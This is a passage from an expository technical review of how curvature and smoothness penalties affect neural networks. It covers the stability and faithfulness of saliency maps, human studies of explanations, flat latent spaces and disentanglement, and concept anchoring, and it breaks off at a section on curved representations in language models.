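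How a smoothness penalty measures distance matters as much as how strong it is. Most penalties compare images pixel by pixel, so shifting a striped shirt sideways by one stripe counts as a large change, while blurring a small tumour out of a scan counts as a tiny one. Enforcing smoothness in pixel distance therefore pushes the network to ignore the tumour. Rosca and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a learned space instead, where inputs with similar meanings are close together. Token embeddings are roughly such a space, which may be one reason JacHess helps.

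## Do smoother classifiers give clearer explanations of their decisions?

To explain one decision by an image classifier, researchers usually draw a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel matters. The simplest kind computes the gradient of f(x), the score the network gives its chosen class, with respect to the pixels, and shows the size of each derivative as brightness. The score is most sensitive to small changes in the brightest pixels.

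Raw gradient maps of ordinary networks tend to look like static, with bright specks scattered over both object and background. Several popular methods average out the specks. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients averages gradients along a line from a blank image to the real one. These methods change the explanation without changing the network. If the smoothness claim is right, one could instead train a smoother network whose plain gradient is already clear.

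### Curvature and unstable maps

A map is of little use if an invisible change to the image rearranges it. The Hessian limits how much the map can change. If H is the largest value of the Hessian's norm between x and x + ε, then

‖∇f(x + ε) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ H ‖ε‖.

A viewer sees relative brightness, so the change matters in proportion to the gradient's own length. Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore use a normalised curvature:

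C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + a small constant).

For small steps, the gradient changes by at most about C‖ε‖ as a fraction of its length.

Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the Hessian's norm is 50 throughout the neighbourhood. The normalised curvature C is then 50 / 5 = 10. A step of 0.02 changes the gradient by at most 50 × 0.02 = 1, or 20 percent of its length, and tilts it by at most 11.5 degrees. A step of 0.2 could change it by 10, which is enough to reverse it. Multiplying the score by ten raises the gradient's length to 50 and the Hessian's norm to 500, which leaves C at 10, so shrinking the network's outputs alone doesn't lower C.

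### Forged explanations

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how much an attacker can change an explanation when curvature is high. They searched for a small change to an image that would make its explanation map match a chosen target while keeping the network's outputs almost constant. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog until its map matched that of a cat. They repeated this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, using a standard pre-trained classifier. The predicted class never changed, the median shift in the outputs was around 0.001, and the alterations were hardly visible.

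The geometry explains why this works. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker moves the image along this surface to a point where the gradient has a different direction. If the surface bends sharply, a short move is enough. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest principal curvature times the distance moved along the surface. They also proved that for networks with softplus activations, this curvature is at most proportional to β. Softplus is a rounded version of the ReLU, and β sets how sharply it bends.

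Their first remedy was to smooth the activation functions only while computing the explanation. This recovered the original maps and made new forgeries harder, but the map then describes a slightly different network from the one that made the decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call this discrepancy the "explanation gap" and measure it by comparing how much fine detail the original and smoothed networks' maps contain. They trained networks with smoother activation functions from the start, so that the plain gradient was simpler and needed less smoothing afterwards. On three image datasets, smoother activation functions gave maps with less fine detail. They assumed that people find such maps easier to understand.

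The Berlin group behind the forgeries also applied its remedy during training. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) combined softplus activations, weight decay and a penalty on the Hessian, estimated with random vectors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper compared each image's explanation map with the map for a slightly noisy copy. The average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient maps and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. Each of the three changes also helped on its own, although strong settings reduced accuracy. Random noise is an easier test than deliberate forgery, so these results are better evidence of the link between curvature and stability than of security against an attacker.

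### Networks built for low curvature

A Hessian penalty is slow to compute and acts only at the training images. Srinivas and colleagues avoid both problems by penalising an upper limit on curvature that doesn't depend on the data. For two functions of one variable in sequence, dividing the chain rule for second derivatives by the overall slope gives

f″/f′ = φ₁″/φ₁′ + φ₁′ · φ₂″/φ₂′,

with each function evaluated at its own input. Each layer contributes its own normalised curvature, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. A layer with a normalised curvature of 1 therefore contributes 10 if the earlier layers stretch their input tenfold. For a full network, the limit adds up such terms over all layers, using the largest value that each factor takes anywhere and an extra factor for the layer's width.

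Linear layers have no curvature, so all of it comes from the activations. The normalised curvature of softplus is at most β, which suggests making β small. Unfortunately its value at zero is log 2/β, which is 6.9 when β is 0.1 and grows without limit as β shrinks. Srinivas and colleagues subtract this constant to get

s₀(x) = (1/β) log((1 + e^(βx))/2).

This centred version passes through the origin for every β. It approaches a ReLU when β is large and the straight line x/2 when β is near zero. Each activation layer learns its own β.

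The slopes need limits too. Spectral normalisation holds the convolutional and fully connected layers to a maximum stretch of 1. The same limit on batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its typical spread, made training diverge or fail to start. Each of these layers therefore learns its own limit γ, which is at least 1. The penalty is

λ_β Σ β_i + λ_γ Σ log γ_j.

The theoretical limit is the product of the slopes, which can grow exponentially with depth. The penalty adds the slopes instead, so it reduces them without directly penalizing their product.

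Srinivas and colleagues tested a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their comparisons included CURE, a direct curvature penalty from *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018), and adversarial training, which finds the small change to each training image that most increases the loss and trains on the altered image. The attack in the table below changes each test image by a distance of at most 0.1, and the figures are averages of two runs.

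| Training | Gradient size | Normalised curvature | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3 | 39.7 | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 270 |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 350 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4 | 38.0 | 100 |
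| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 500 |

The combined method cut normalised curvature by a factor of nearly eleven with almost no loss of accuracy. Under random noise, its network's gradients changed about a tenth as much, in relative terms, as the standard network's, and the trend followed the theoretical bound closely. This is good evidence that lower curvature makes gradient maps more stable.

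The guarantee covers only very small changes to the image, though. For a step of 0.001, the average figures give a bound on the relative change of about 27 percent for the standard network and 2.5 percent for the combined one. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, changing each by one grey level out of 256 is a step of about 0.22. At that distance, the approximate bound for the combined network is over 500 percent, which is too loose to rule anything out.

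Low curvature also did little for robustness without a penalty on the gradient. Accuracy under attack rose by only two points in the low-curvature network, but by more than 23 with the gradient penalty. This is consistent with the theory, because a small step ε changes the loss by at most about ‖ε‖ ‖∇f‖ (1 + C‖ε‖), which depends mainly on the size of the gradient. The special layers may not be needed, since plain softplus with weight decay reached the same curvature in less time, but the main comparison doesn't include that simpler recipe with a gradient penalty. Srinivas and colleagues didn't test their method on attention layers, study learning from few examples or show any maps to people.

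### An early test with people

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already suspected that maps were noisy because the networks were oversensitive. They warned that averaging the noise away might hide a real sensitivity to background pixels. Instead, they trained networks with Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. On three sets of small images, the resulting maps looked smoother and more sensible to them, but they wrote that they could not make quantitative claims about this.

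Ross and Doshi-Velez ran a pilot study that showed 11 people altered images of digits, not the maps. An attack had changed the images until a network misread them, and the participants named the two digits they found most plausible. Such attacks follow the gradient, so if the gradient reflects the real shapes of digits, an image altered to pass for a 3 should start to look like a 3 to a person.

On handwritten digits, participants took the altered image for the attacker's target in 16.4 percent of cases with the penalised network and 2.0 percent with the ordinary one. On house numbers, the figures were 46.3 and 40.0 percent. A second measure was how often the network's mistake was reasonable. With the penalty, this rose from 26.0 to 41.8 percent on handwritten digits and from 63.3 to 81.5 percent on house numbers, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.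 This measure is generous, because a mistake counts as reasonable if the participant couldn't recognise any digit.

Later work supports the claim about robustness, as the table shows. It also suggests that lower curvature helps explain the clearer maps. The gradient penalty contains no second derivatives, yet it cut normalised curvature by two thirds, so Ross and Doshi-Velez were probably reducing curvature without intending to. They also judged the maps of adversarially trained networks to be only slightly clearer than ordinary ones, but they trained with a simple one-step attack. Networks trained against stronger attacks have since produced the maps that people rate most highly.

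### How people rate the maps

Adversarial training is an indirect and expensive way to smooth a network. If δ is the worst small change to an image, the loss after that change is approximately

L + δ·∇L + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is now the Hessian of the loss. Keeping this sum low requires both a small gradient and a small curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also observed that adversarial training lowers the curvature of the loss.

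The most relevant medical study, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021), compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones. The second adversarially trained network normalised real and altered images separately to avoid excessive smoothing. Six radiologists rated how well the saliency maps pointed to the disease in 100 X-rays, 100 MRI images and 100 CT images, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 5 (clear and unambiguous).

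| Images | Standard | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but from a very low baseline. On this scale, 2 stands for a "doubtful" connection and 3 for a definite but partial one. The best maps came from the design meant to limit smoothing, so more smoothing is not always better. A smaller check supports this. One radiologist gave an average of 1.35 to maps from a network trained on images with strong random noise, and 2.14 to maps from an adversarially trained one. Since training on noise acts much like a Jacobian penalty, a lower average slope may not be enough to produce good maps, although the two kinds of training may also have differed in strength. Han and colleagues leave open whether any of these maps would improve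 diagnosis.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The maps came from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one that also blurred its internal feature maps. On a five-point scale, the students' average ratings for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision were 2.08, 2.99 and 3.33, in that order. Their average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When asked which of three maps side by side was most comprehensible, 58 percent chose the one from the network with blurring, 27 percent the one from the network with adversarial training alone, and 15 percent the one from the ordinary network.

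Other measurements from the same study make these ratings harder to interpret. The two networks that the students trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. Faithfulness hardly changed, even though the students' ratings rose by about half or more. Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the pixels that a map marked as important and recording how far accuracy fell. The three networks scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on pictures of clothing, and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on CIFAR-10.

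The results for stability were also mixed. Adversarial training made the maps more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, but less stable relative to the change in the network's output. Blurring partly reversed this loss of stability. Some of the loss may come from the measure itself, because an adversarially trained network's outputs change less, which makes the same change in the map count for more.

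### Do the maps help people understand a classifier?

A stricter test is to give people a task that requires understanding, such as predicting the network's answer. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants made predictions about photographs of faces with a model's help. Some saw faithful maps from a good model, while others saw random maps or maps from a model that had learned misleading cues. None of the maps significantly affected participants' accuracy, their trust in the model's predictions or their understanding of the model.

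Other results are more encouraging. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), people tried to predict how a classifier would label an image. Saliency maps and example images improved their predictions when the classifier was wrong. Without these explanations, people seemed to assume it would be right. The benefit varied so much with the type of image that a single average would be misleading.

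*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested how well people understood a model by asking them to edit hotel reviews so that the model became less confident that a review was fake or genuine. Seeing the word weights of a linear model helped participants do this. For the language model BERT, popular explanations of individual decisions gave no advantage over no explanation, but a list of word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help.

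A linear model has zero curvature, and one list of weights describes it everywhere, so this result gives some support to the idea that simpler functions are easier to understand. But it comes from comparing very different kinds of model, so we can infer little from it about moderately smoothing a deep network. Han, Bhusal and their colleagues varied the network's smoothness in their studies, but asked only for ratings. The three studies that tested performance did not compare smoothed and unsmoothed versions of the same classifier. A direct test of the claim would have people predict the errors of two equally accurate networks that differ in curvature.

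### Clean maps and faithful maps

Lower curvature improves faithfulness in one sense, because the gradient remains accurate further from the image. But a stable explanation is not necessarily useful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that minimising an explanation's sensitivity without any other constraint gives the same trivial explanation for every input.

The best evidence that smoother networks have more faithful saliency maps comes from images where the relevant region is known. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) placed a handwritten digit and a meaningless patch one above the other, in random order. Only the digit determined the class. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, apparently because the digit occupied the patch's position in other images. The gradients of adversarially trained networks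 highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues also trained new networks on versions of real images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. If a map ranks pixels correctly by importance, the highest-ranked pixels should give better accuracy. Maps from adversarially trained networks passed this test consistently, while maps from ordinary networks failed badly on some datasets. This is much stronger evidence than ratings of appearance, but adversarial training changes more about a network than its curvature.

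The direction of smoothing also seems to matter. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients look meaningful when a network is less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural images than to changes from one natural image to another. They distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, so on their account a network can also be too smooth. Their experiments support this, but they measured agreement with human perception by comparing gradients with those of generative models, not by asking people.

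Saliency maps from adversarially trained networks may look clean partly because of the kind of attack used in training. The usual attack can change every pixel by up to ε, which for small ε changes the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but with ε = 0.01 the attack can move the score by 0.07 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Training therefore favours the second gradient, which is concentrated on one pixel. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, showing that among equally accurate classifiers, such training favours those with a small sum of absolute derivatives and low complexity. The resulting map can correctly describe the network's gradient, but some pixels may be dark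 because of the attack rather than because they carry no information.

A gradient map can contain structure that has nothing to do with the decision. Classifiers turn their scores into probabilities using only the differences between scores. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score therefore leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but it adds the gradient of g to every class's map. With a suitable g, the map for "dog" could show almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret made this observation in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), and the later work on low-curvature networks uses gradients of the loss for this reason.

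Even a faithful saliency map explains a classifier's output, not its representation. Consider a classifier that computes 512 numbers and then applies a linear readout. If we rotate the 512-dimensional space and rotate the readout's weights to compensate, the scores, their gradients and curvature, and the saliency maps stay the same for every image. But each of the 512 numbers is now a mixture of the old ones, so a number that used to track the tilt of a head may no longer track anything recognisable. Good saliency maps are therefore not evidence that people can interpret the individual dimensions of a smooth representation.

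## Do flatter latent spaces have dimensions that people can read?

Autoencoders make it easy to test individual latent dimensions, because the decoder converts any point in latent space into an image. If changing one number rotates a chair without changing its shape or colour, people can read that dimension as the chair's orientation.

The argument for flatness is that it makes moving between points in latent space more reliable. Suppose an autoencoder has been trained on pictures of a cow from every side, and someone draws a straight line in latent space from the front view to the side view. If the representations lie on a flat set, the line can stay inside it, so the decoder receives only points like those it was trained on. If the set is curved, the line leaves it, as a straight tunnel between two cities leaves the Earth's surface, and the decoder may produce a blur or two overlapping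 cows.

### Flattening the representations

Flatness alone doesn't make the change gradual, since equal steps along the line could still turn the cow by very unequal amounts. In *Learning low bending and low distortion manifold embeddings* (2021), Braunsmann, Rajković and colleagues therefore penalise bending and distortion together. Their training data consist of pairs of similar images x and y, the true distance d between them along the data surface, and the image m that lies halfway. For an encoder φ, the penalty is the average over all pairs of

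γ( ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / d ) + λ ‖ 8 [ ½(φ(x) + φ(y)) − φ(m) ] / d² ‖²,

where γ(s) = s² + 1/s² − 2.

The first term is zero only when the latent distance equals the true one. It grows if the representations shrink, so the encoder can't lower the penalty by scaling them all down. The second term compares the midpoint of the two representations with the representation of the halfway image. It approximates a second derivative along the data surface.

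That last detail reverses the earlier result for the half-circle of radius 1. The points at 0 and 90 degrees are π/2 apart along the circle. An encoder that copies its input puts the midpoint of their representations at (0.5, 0.5) but the halfway image at (0.71, 0.71), so the second term is about 0.9λ. An encoder that outputs the angle makes both terms zero, so this penalty favours the flat interval.

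Braunsmann and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated images of shadows on a sundial, blurred ellipses and a rotating cow. When they preserved distances but set λ to zero, straight lines in latent space between views of the cow didn't decode to a turning cow. With λ = 10, the lines did decode to a turning cow over moderate distances, although the decoder had never trained on points along them. The interpolation error fell as λ rose, and levelled off at around 5.

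This is good evidence that flattening improves interpolation, but the training data already contained the correct distances and halfway images, which are rarely available for photographs. Flatness also required more dimensions. An object's orientation has three degrees of freedom, and five latent dimensions are enough to represent all orientations smoothly without overlap, but the encoder used nine. A flatter representation can therefore give a person more numbers to read.

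### Flattening the decoder's output

Other penalties act on the surface that the decoder traces in data space as its latent input varies. In *On Explicit Curvature Regularization in Deep Generative Models*, Lee and Park (2023) distinguish between the extrinsic and intrinsic curvature of such surfaces. A cylinder bends in space but unrolls into a flat sheet without stretching, so it has only extrinsic curvature. A sphere also bends in space but can't be flattened without stretching or tearing, so it has both.

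Let J be the decoder's Jacobian and G = JᵀJ, which converts small latent steps into distances on the surface. The two penalties are the averages of

intrinsic: [ tr(G⁻¹ Ric) ]²

extrinsic: ½ Σ_ij (G⁻¹)_ij tr( ∂_iT ∂_jT ), with T = J G⁻¹ Jᵀ.

Ric is the Ricci curvature, a matrix computed from G and its derivatives. T projects vectors onto the surface's tangent plane, so the extrinsic penalty measures how fast that plane tilts as you move along the surface.

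The main test used human poses, each made up of 25 body points in three dimensions. Lee and Park added noise to the training poses and measured how accurately autoencoders with eight latent dimensions reconstructed clean ones. At the higher noise level, the squared error, in thousandths, was 15.4 for a plain autoencoder, 2.48 for a contractive autoencoder, 2.40 with the extrinsic curvature penalty and 2.37 with the intrinsic one. At the lower noise level, a penalty on distortion that used only first derivatives gave an error of 2.18, against 2.20 for the better curvature penalty. The curvature penalties therefore improved little on methods that need less computation, and they made training take about 12 and 35 times as long as for the plain autoencoder. Lee and Park did not examine what any latent dimension meant.

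Kim, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2024), in *Γ-VAE*, do make a claim about interpretability. Their starting point is the variational autoencoder, or VAE, whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent dimension instead of a single point. The decoder has to reconstruct the input from a random point in that small cloud, and a further cost pulls the clouds towards a standard normal distribution. Kim and colleagues split the decoder's second derivative into a part that lies along the output surface and a part perpendicular to it, and add

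γ ‖along‖² + δ ‖perpendicular‖²,

with lengths measured relative to G. The part along the surface distorts the latent grid, and the perpendicular part bends the surface. If both are zero, the decoder is linear and the method behaves like principal component analysis (PCA), the classical way to fit a flat plane to data.

They applied this to gene activity in thousands of healthy and cancerous tissue samples. In a three-dimensional latent space, the activity of immune genes changed steadily from blood to brain, and nine healthy tissues lay in a consistent direction from the cancers that arise in them. The map was also stable when Kim and colleagues left out each of 33 cancer types in turn, retrained from a new random start, and then placed the missing cancer on the new map. The missing cancer's distances to the other tissues had a rank correlation of 0.9 with those on the full map, compared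 with 0.67 for a VAE without the curvature penalties and 0.58 for UMAP, a popular mapping method.

A second dataset followed blood stem cells as they specialised. A simple classifier predicted the cells' eventual type with 60 percent accuracy from three latent dimensions and 49 percent from three dimensions of PCA. PCA is perfectly flat, so the best representation here kept some curvature.

Kim and colleagues define "interpretable" to mean that "the geometry of this embedding is only mildly distorted in gene space". They found the meaningful directions by looking at where known tissues appeared in the embedding. A stable map is useful to a biologist, but the penalty does not require its three coordinates to match those directions.

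### Why flatness doesn't choose the axes

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers for a drawn shape, its colour c (from blue to red) and its size s. Now turn the latent axes by 45 degrees, so that the encoder outputs

u = (c + s)/√2 and w = (s − c)/√2.

Raising u alone makes the shape redder and larger, and raising w alone makes it bluer and larger, so neither number has a simple meaning any more. But the rotation leaves the geometry of the latent space unchanged, and the decoder can undo it just as a classifier's readout can.

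A Frobenius-norm penalty stays the same too. Say that colour changes by 3 per unit of one input and size by 1 per unit of another. The Jacobian's rows are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and its squared entries add up to 10. After the turn the rows are (3/√2, 1/√2) and (−3/√2, 1/√2), and the sum is 4.5 + 0.5 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 10. For any rotation R,

‖RJ‖²_F = tr(JᵀRᵀRJ) = tr(JᵀJ) = ‖J‖²_F,

because RᵀR is the identity. Second derivatives behave the same way. For each pair of inputs they form a list with one entry per latent dimension, and a rotation turns that list without changing its length. Katende's curvature cost therefore gives the readable encoder and the scrambled one identical scores.

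The other penalties have the same limitation. Braunsmann and colleagues note that rigid motions leave their penalty unchanged. Lee and Park prove that their extrinsic measure stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of latent coordinates, including one that warps the axes. The penalties in *Γ-VAE* stay the same under any reversible linear change of coordinates, because the change in G cancels the change in the second derivatives.

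Flatness can still help someone looking for a direction in latent space that corresponds to a concept. If the decoder is nearly linear, a direction that makes one shape redder will also make other shapes redder, but finding that direction requires another method.

### Penalties that prefer some axes

To escape the problem, a penalty has to treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, do this with the decoder's second derivatives, or more exactly those of a generator, which makes images from random latent points without an encoder. For one output number, let H be its Hessian with respect to the latent dimensions. The penalty is

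Σ_{i≠j} H_ij².

The off-diagonal entry H_ij is zero when changing dimension j does not alter the effect of dimension i. For a generator with many outputs, Peebles and colleagues take the largest penalty across the outputs.

If an output depends on colour and size as c² + 3s², its Hessian has 2 and 6 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty, which sums the squared off-diagonal entries, is 0. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both diagonal entries become 4 and the off-diagonal entries have magnitude 2, so the penalty is 8. An ordinary Frobenius penalty sums all the squared entries, which gives 40 in both cases, so it doesn't favour either set of axes.

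This method works only if the decoder is curved. If the decoder is perfectly flat, every entry of the Hessian is zero whichever way the axes point, so the penalty is the same for all of them. The penalty can also be lower for the wrong axes. For example, the total amount of red in a picture is roughly the redness of the shape, c, times its area, s. The Hessian of cs has off-diagonal entries of 1, which give a penalty of 2. In the turned coordinates the same product is (u² − w²)/2, whose off-diagonal entries are zero, so the scrambled version has the lower penalty for that output.

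Peebles and colleagues point out that it isn't a smoothness penalty either. The function βz³ has only one input, so its Hessian has no off-diagonal entries, yet a large β can make it arbitrarily steep. They estimate the penalty using random vectors v with entries of +1 or −1, because the variance of vᵀHv is then twice the sum above. They compute vᵀHv from three nearby outputs, [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)]/ε², where G is now the generator. This also works for ReLU networks, because the three points can lie on different sides of a kink.

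On a mixture of sketches and photographs of shoes, fine-tuning with the penalty produced a latent dimension that turned sketches into photographs. The largest Hessian entry lay on the diagonal for 81 percent of pixels, up from 66 percent. In artificial scenes with four varying properties, six of the twelve latent dimensions kept a noticeable effect and the rest had almost none, which leaves fewer dimensions to interpret. In scenes with two objects, however, one dimension still changed the colour of both. Image quality also got worse on most datasets. On the shoes, a standard measure of the distance from real images was 17.3 with the penalty and 10.8 after the same amount of ordinary training. Peebles and colleagues judged the meanings of the dimensions by eye.

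Training a variational autoencoder also mildly favours some axes over others. If colour has to be accurate to within 0.1 and size only to within 0.5, the encoder's cloud of possible codes for each input should be narrow along the colour direction and wide along the size direction. The encoder can describe this cloud with one spread per dimension if colour and size each have their own axis, but not if the cloud is rotated 45 degrees into a tilted ellipse. If both properties need the same accuracy, the cloud is round and no axes are favoured.

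A representation is disentangled when each of its dimensions follows one underlying property of the data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that for any set of two or more independent latent variables, there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every old one but the overall distribution stays the same. For example, rotating two independent normal variables with equal spread by 45 degrees does this. Both versions generate the same images equally often, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which is right. The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, but success depends on assumptions built into the method that happen to fit the data, as with the Hessian penalty.

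Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts on each of seven image datasets. The random start and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method. Some models were good, but the team found no reliable way to identify them without labels. They also found no sign that disentangled representations reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks, which counts against a link between interpretability and learning from few examples. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), states more cautiously that more disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce that number. It also reports that measures of disentanglement sometimes disagree.

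### What happens when people use the dimensions

Measures of disentanglement compare latent dimensions with known properties of artificial data and don't involve people. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) devised a test with human participants. Each participant sees two images from the same decoder, along with one slider for each latent dimension of the first image, and moves the sliders until the first image matches the second. Someone who knows what each slider does can do this directly instead of by trial and error.

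An image counted as matched at 90 percent agreement, or 75 percent for handwritten digits. Participants could skip a puzzle after 30 or 45 seconds. The online study had 15 people per condition. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, and all representations in it have five dimensions.

| Representation | Simple shapes | Line-and-wave charts | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15 | 34 | 38 |
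| Variational autoencoder | 51 | 63 | 40 |
| VAE with a penalty on dependence between dimensions | – | – | 62 |
| The same, with digit labels in training | – | – | 73 |
| True properties of the data | 75 | 83 | – |

Interviews with ten students supported the ranking for digits, though the groups were small and people varied a lot. When Ross and colleagues invited the students to name the sliders, only a fifth on average could name any given slider of the five-dimensional ordinary autoencoder. With digit labels, at least four in five named each slider, and several people independently called the same one "digit" or "number". Average success rates barely changed from five dimensions to ten. The study probably understates the gap at ten dimensions, because it dropped online participants who solved no digit puzzles. It kept 88 percent of those who used the labelled version and 42 percent of those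 who used the ordinary autoencoder.

Ross and colleagues also ran an easier test, which gave misleading results. They showed people example images and asked whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. On the charts, participants scored 81 percent with the ordinary autoencoder and 65 percent with the true properties. Interviews suggested that people were matching pictures without trying to understand the dimensions. This is a reason to be cautious about studies in which researchers judge a dimension meaningful by looking at a row of generated images.

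None of these comparisons varied curvature on its own. The comparison between ordinary and variational autoencoders (VAEs) comes closest, because a VAE's decoder has to tolerate noise in its input, which pushes it to be smooth. The VAE helped greatly on the artificial data but hardly at all on the digits, and even that gain may come from the VAE's preference for certain axes rather than smoothness. The clearest improvement on the digits came from adding labels.

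### Fixing a concept in place with a few labels

If labels help this much, it may be simpler to decide in advance where a concept should go. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested this with small autoencoders that reproduce colours from their red, green and blue values. The encoder scales every representation ẑ to length 1. For the few examples labelled "red", the training loss includes

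1 − ẑ·v,

where v is the first latent axis. Turning a perfectly placed red by 45 degrees away from that axis raises this cost from 0 to 0.29, so the rotation problem disappears for the labelled concept. The other colours remain free to arrange themselves, apart from a term that keeps representations from crowding together.

About 83 labels were enough in a training run of 96,064 samples, although the labels were deliberately unreliable. In the project's first experiments, described in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* (2025), even pure red received its label only half the time. Those experiments also drew vivid colours towards a chosen plane, where the other hues formed a colour wheel without any labels for their positions. The wheel is easy to read although it is curved, and some concepts inside language models also form curves.

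Knowing where red is represented makes it possible to remove it. Fraser and Wielopolski subtracted the part of each representation that pointed along v. The squared error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, about what mid-grey output would give, while the errors for lime and purple stayed at zero. Permanently setting that dimension's weights to zero was less selective. It damaged cyan as much as red, because nothing had stopped the network from using the same axis for both. When they pushed all colours off the axis early in training and then drew red onto it, deleting the dimension removed red (error 0.34) and left cyan intact.

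These figures come from the best of 60 training runs. Across runs of the second design, similarity to red explained an average of 86 percent of the variation in error after deletion, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the result is less dependable than it appears from the best run.

The same project also tested a smoother training schedule, which changed the strengths of the penalties gradually instead of in abrupt steps. The gradual schedule avoided sudden jumps in the loss, but it was noisier than the stepped one partway through training, and the final latent spaces were almost identical. Showing the network the full range of colours from the start helped more. When training began with only six colours, about a quarter of runs ended with the hues out of order.

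Colours are an easy case because they have only three dimensions and an obvious geometry. According to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026), a later summary of the project, the method's most pressing test is in transformers, where information about a deleted concept might still pass through residual connections or attention to other tokens. It is also unclear how many labels an abstract concept such as deception would need, and how many concepts a network could hold in fixed places before its performance suffered.

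## When does a network need curved representations?

Large language models arrange some concepts along curves, like Fraser and Wielopolski's colour wheel, but without being trained to do so. If those curves help a network perform its task, a penalty that flattens them could make it perform worse.

### What a straight line can't do

Suppose a network places the numbers 1 to 7 along a straight line, so that the number n has the representation a + n·b, where a and b are fixed vectors. A linear readout with weights w then gives the score

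w·(a + n b) = w·a + n (w·b).

As n grows, this score rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. It can peak at 1 or 7 but not at 4, because the score at 4 is always the average of the scores at 3 and 5. Uneven spacing doesn't help, since the score still can't rise and then fall along the line.

If the numbers lie on a circle, with n at (cos θ_n, sin θ_n), a readout can pick out the number m by using m's own representation as its weights. The score for n is cos(θ_n − θ_m), which is 1 when n = m and lower for every other number. With the days of the week spaced evenly around the circle, the readout for Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, −0.22 for Monday and Friday, and −0.90 for Saturday and Sunday.

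A network that can compare several readouts can choose the right answer from a list even when it represents numbers along a straight line. Suppose a number is at position t on the line, and the readout for m gives m·t − m²/2. This equals t²/2 − (t − m)²/2, so the readout whose m is closest to t scores highest. The network needs a curve when a single readout has to respond most strongly to a middle value. A curve also helps when there are many values to keep apart.

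### How a language model counts characters

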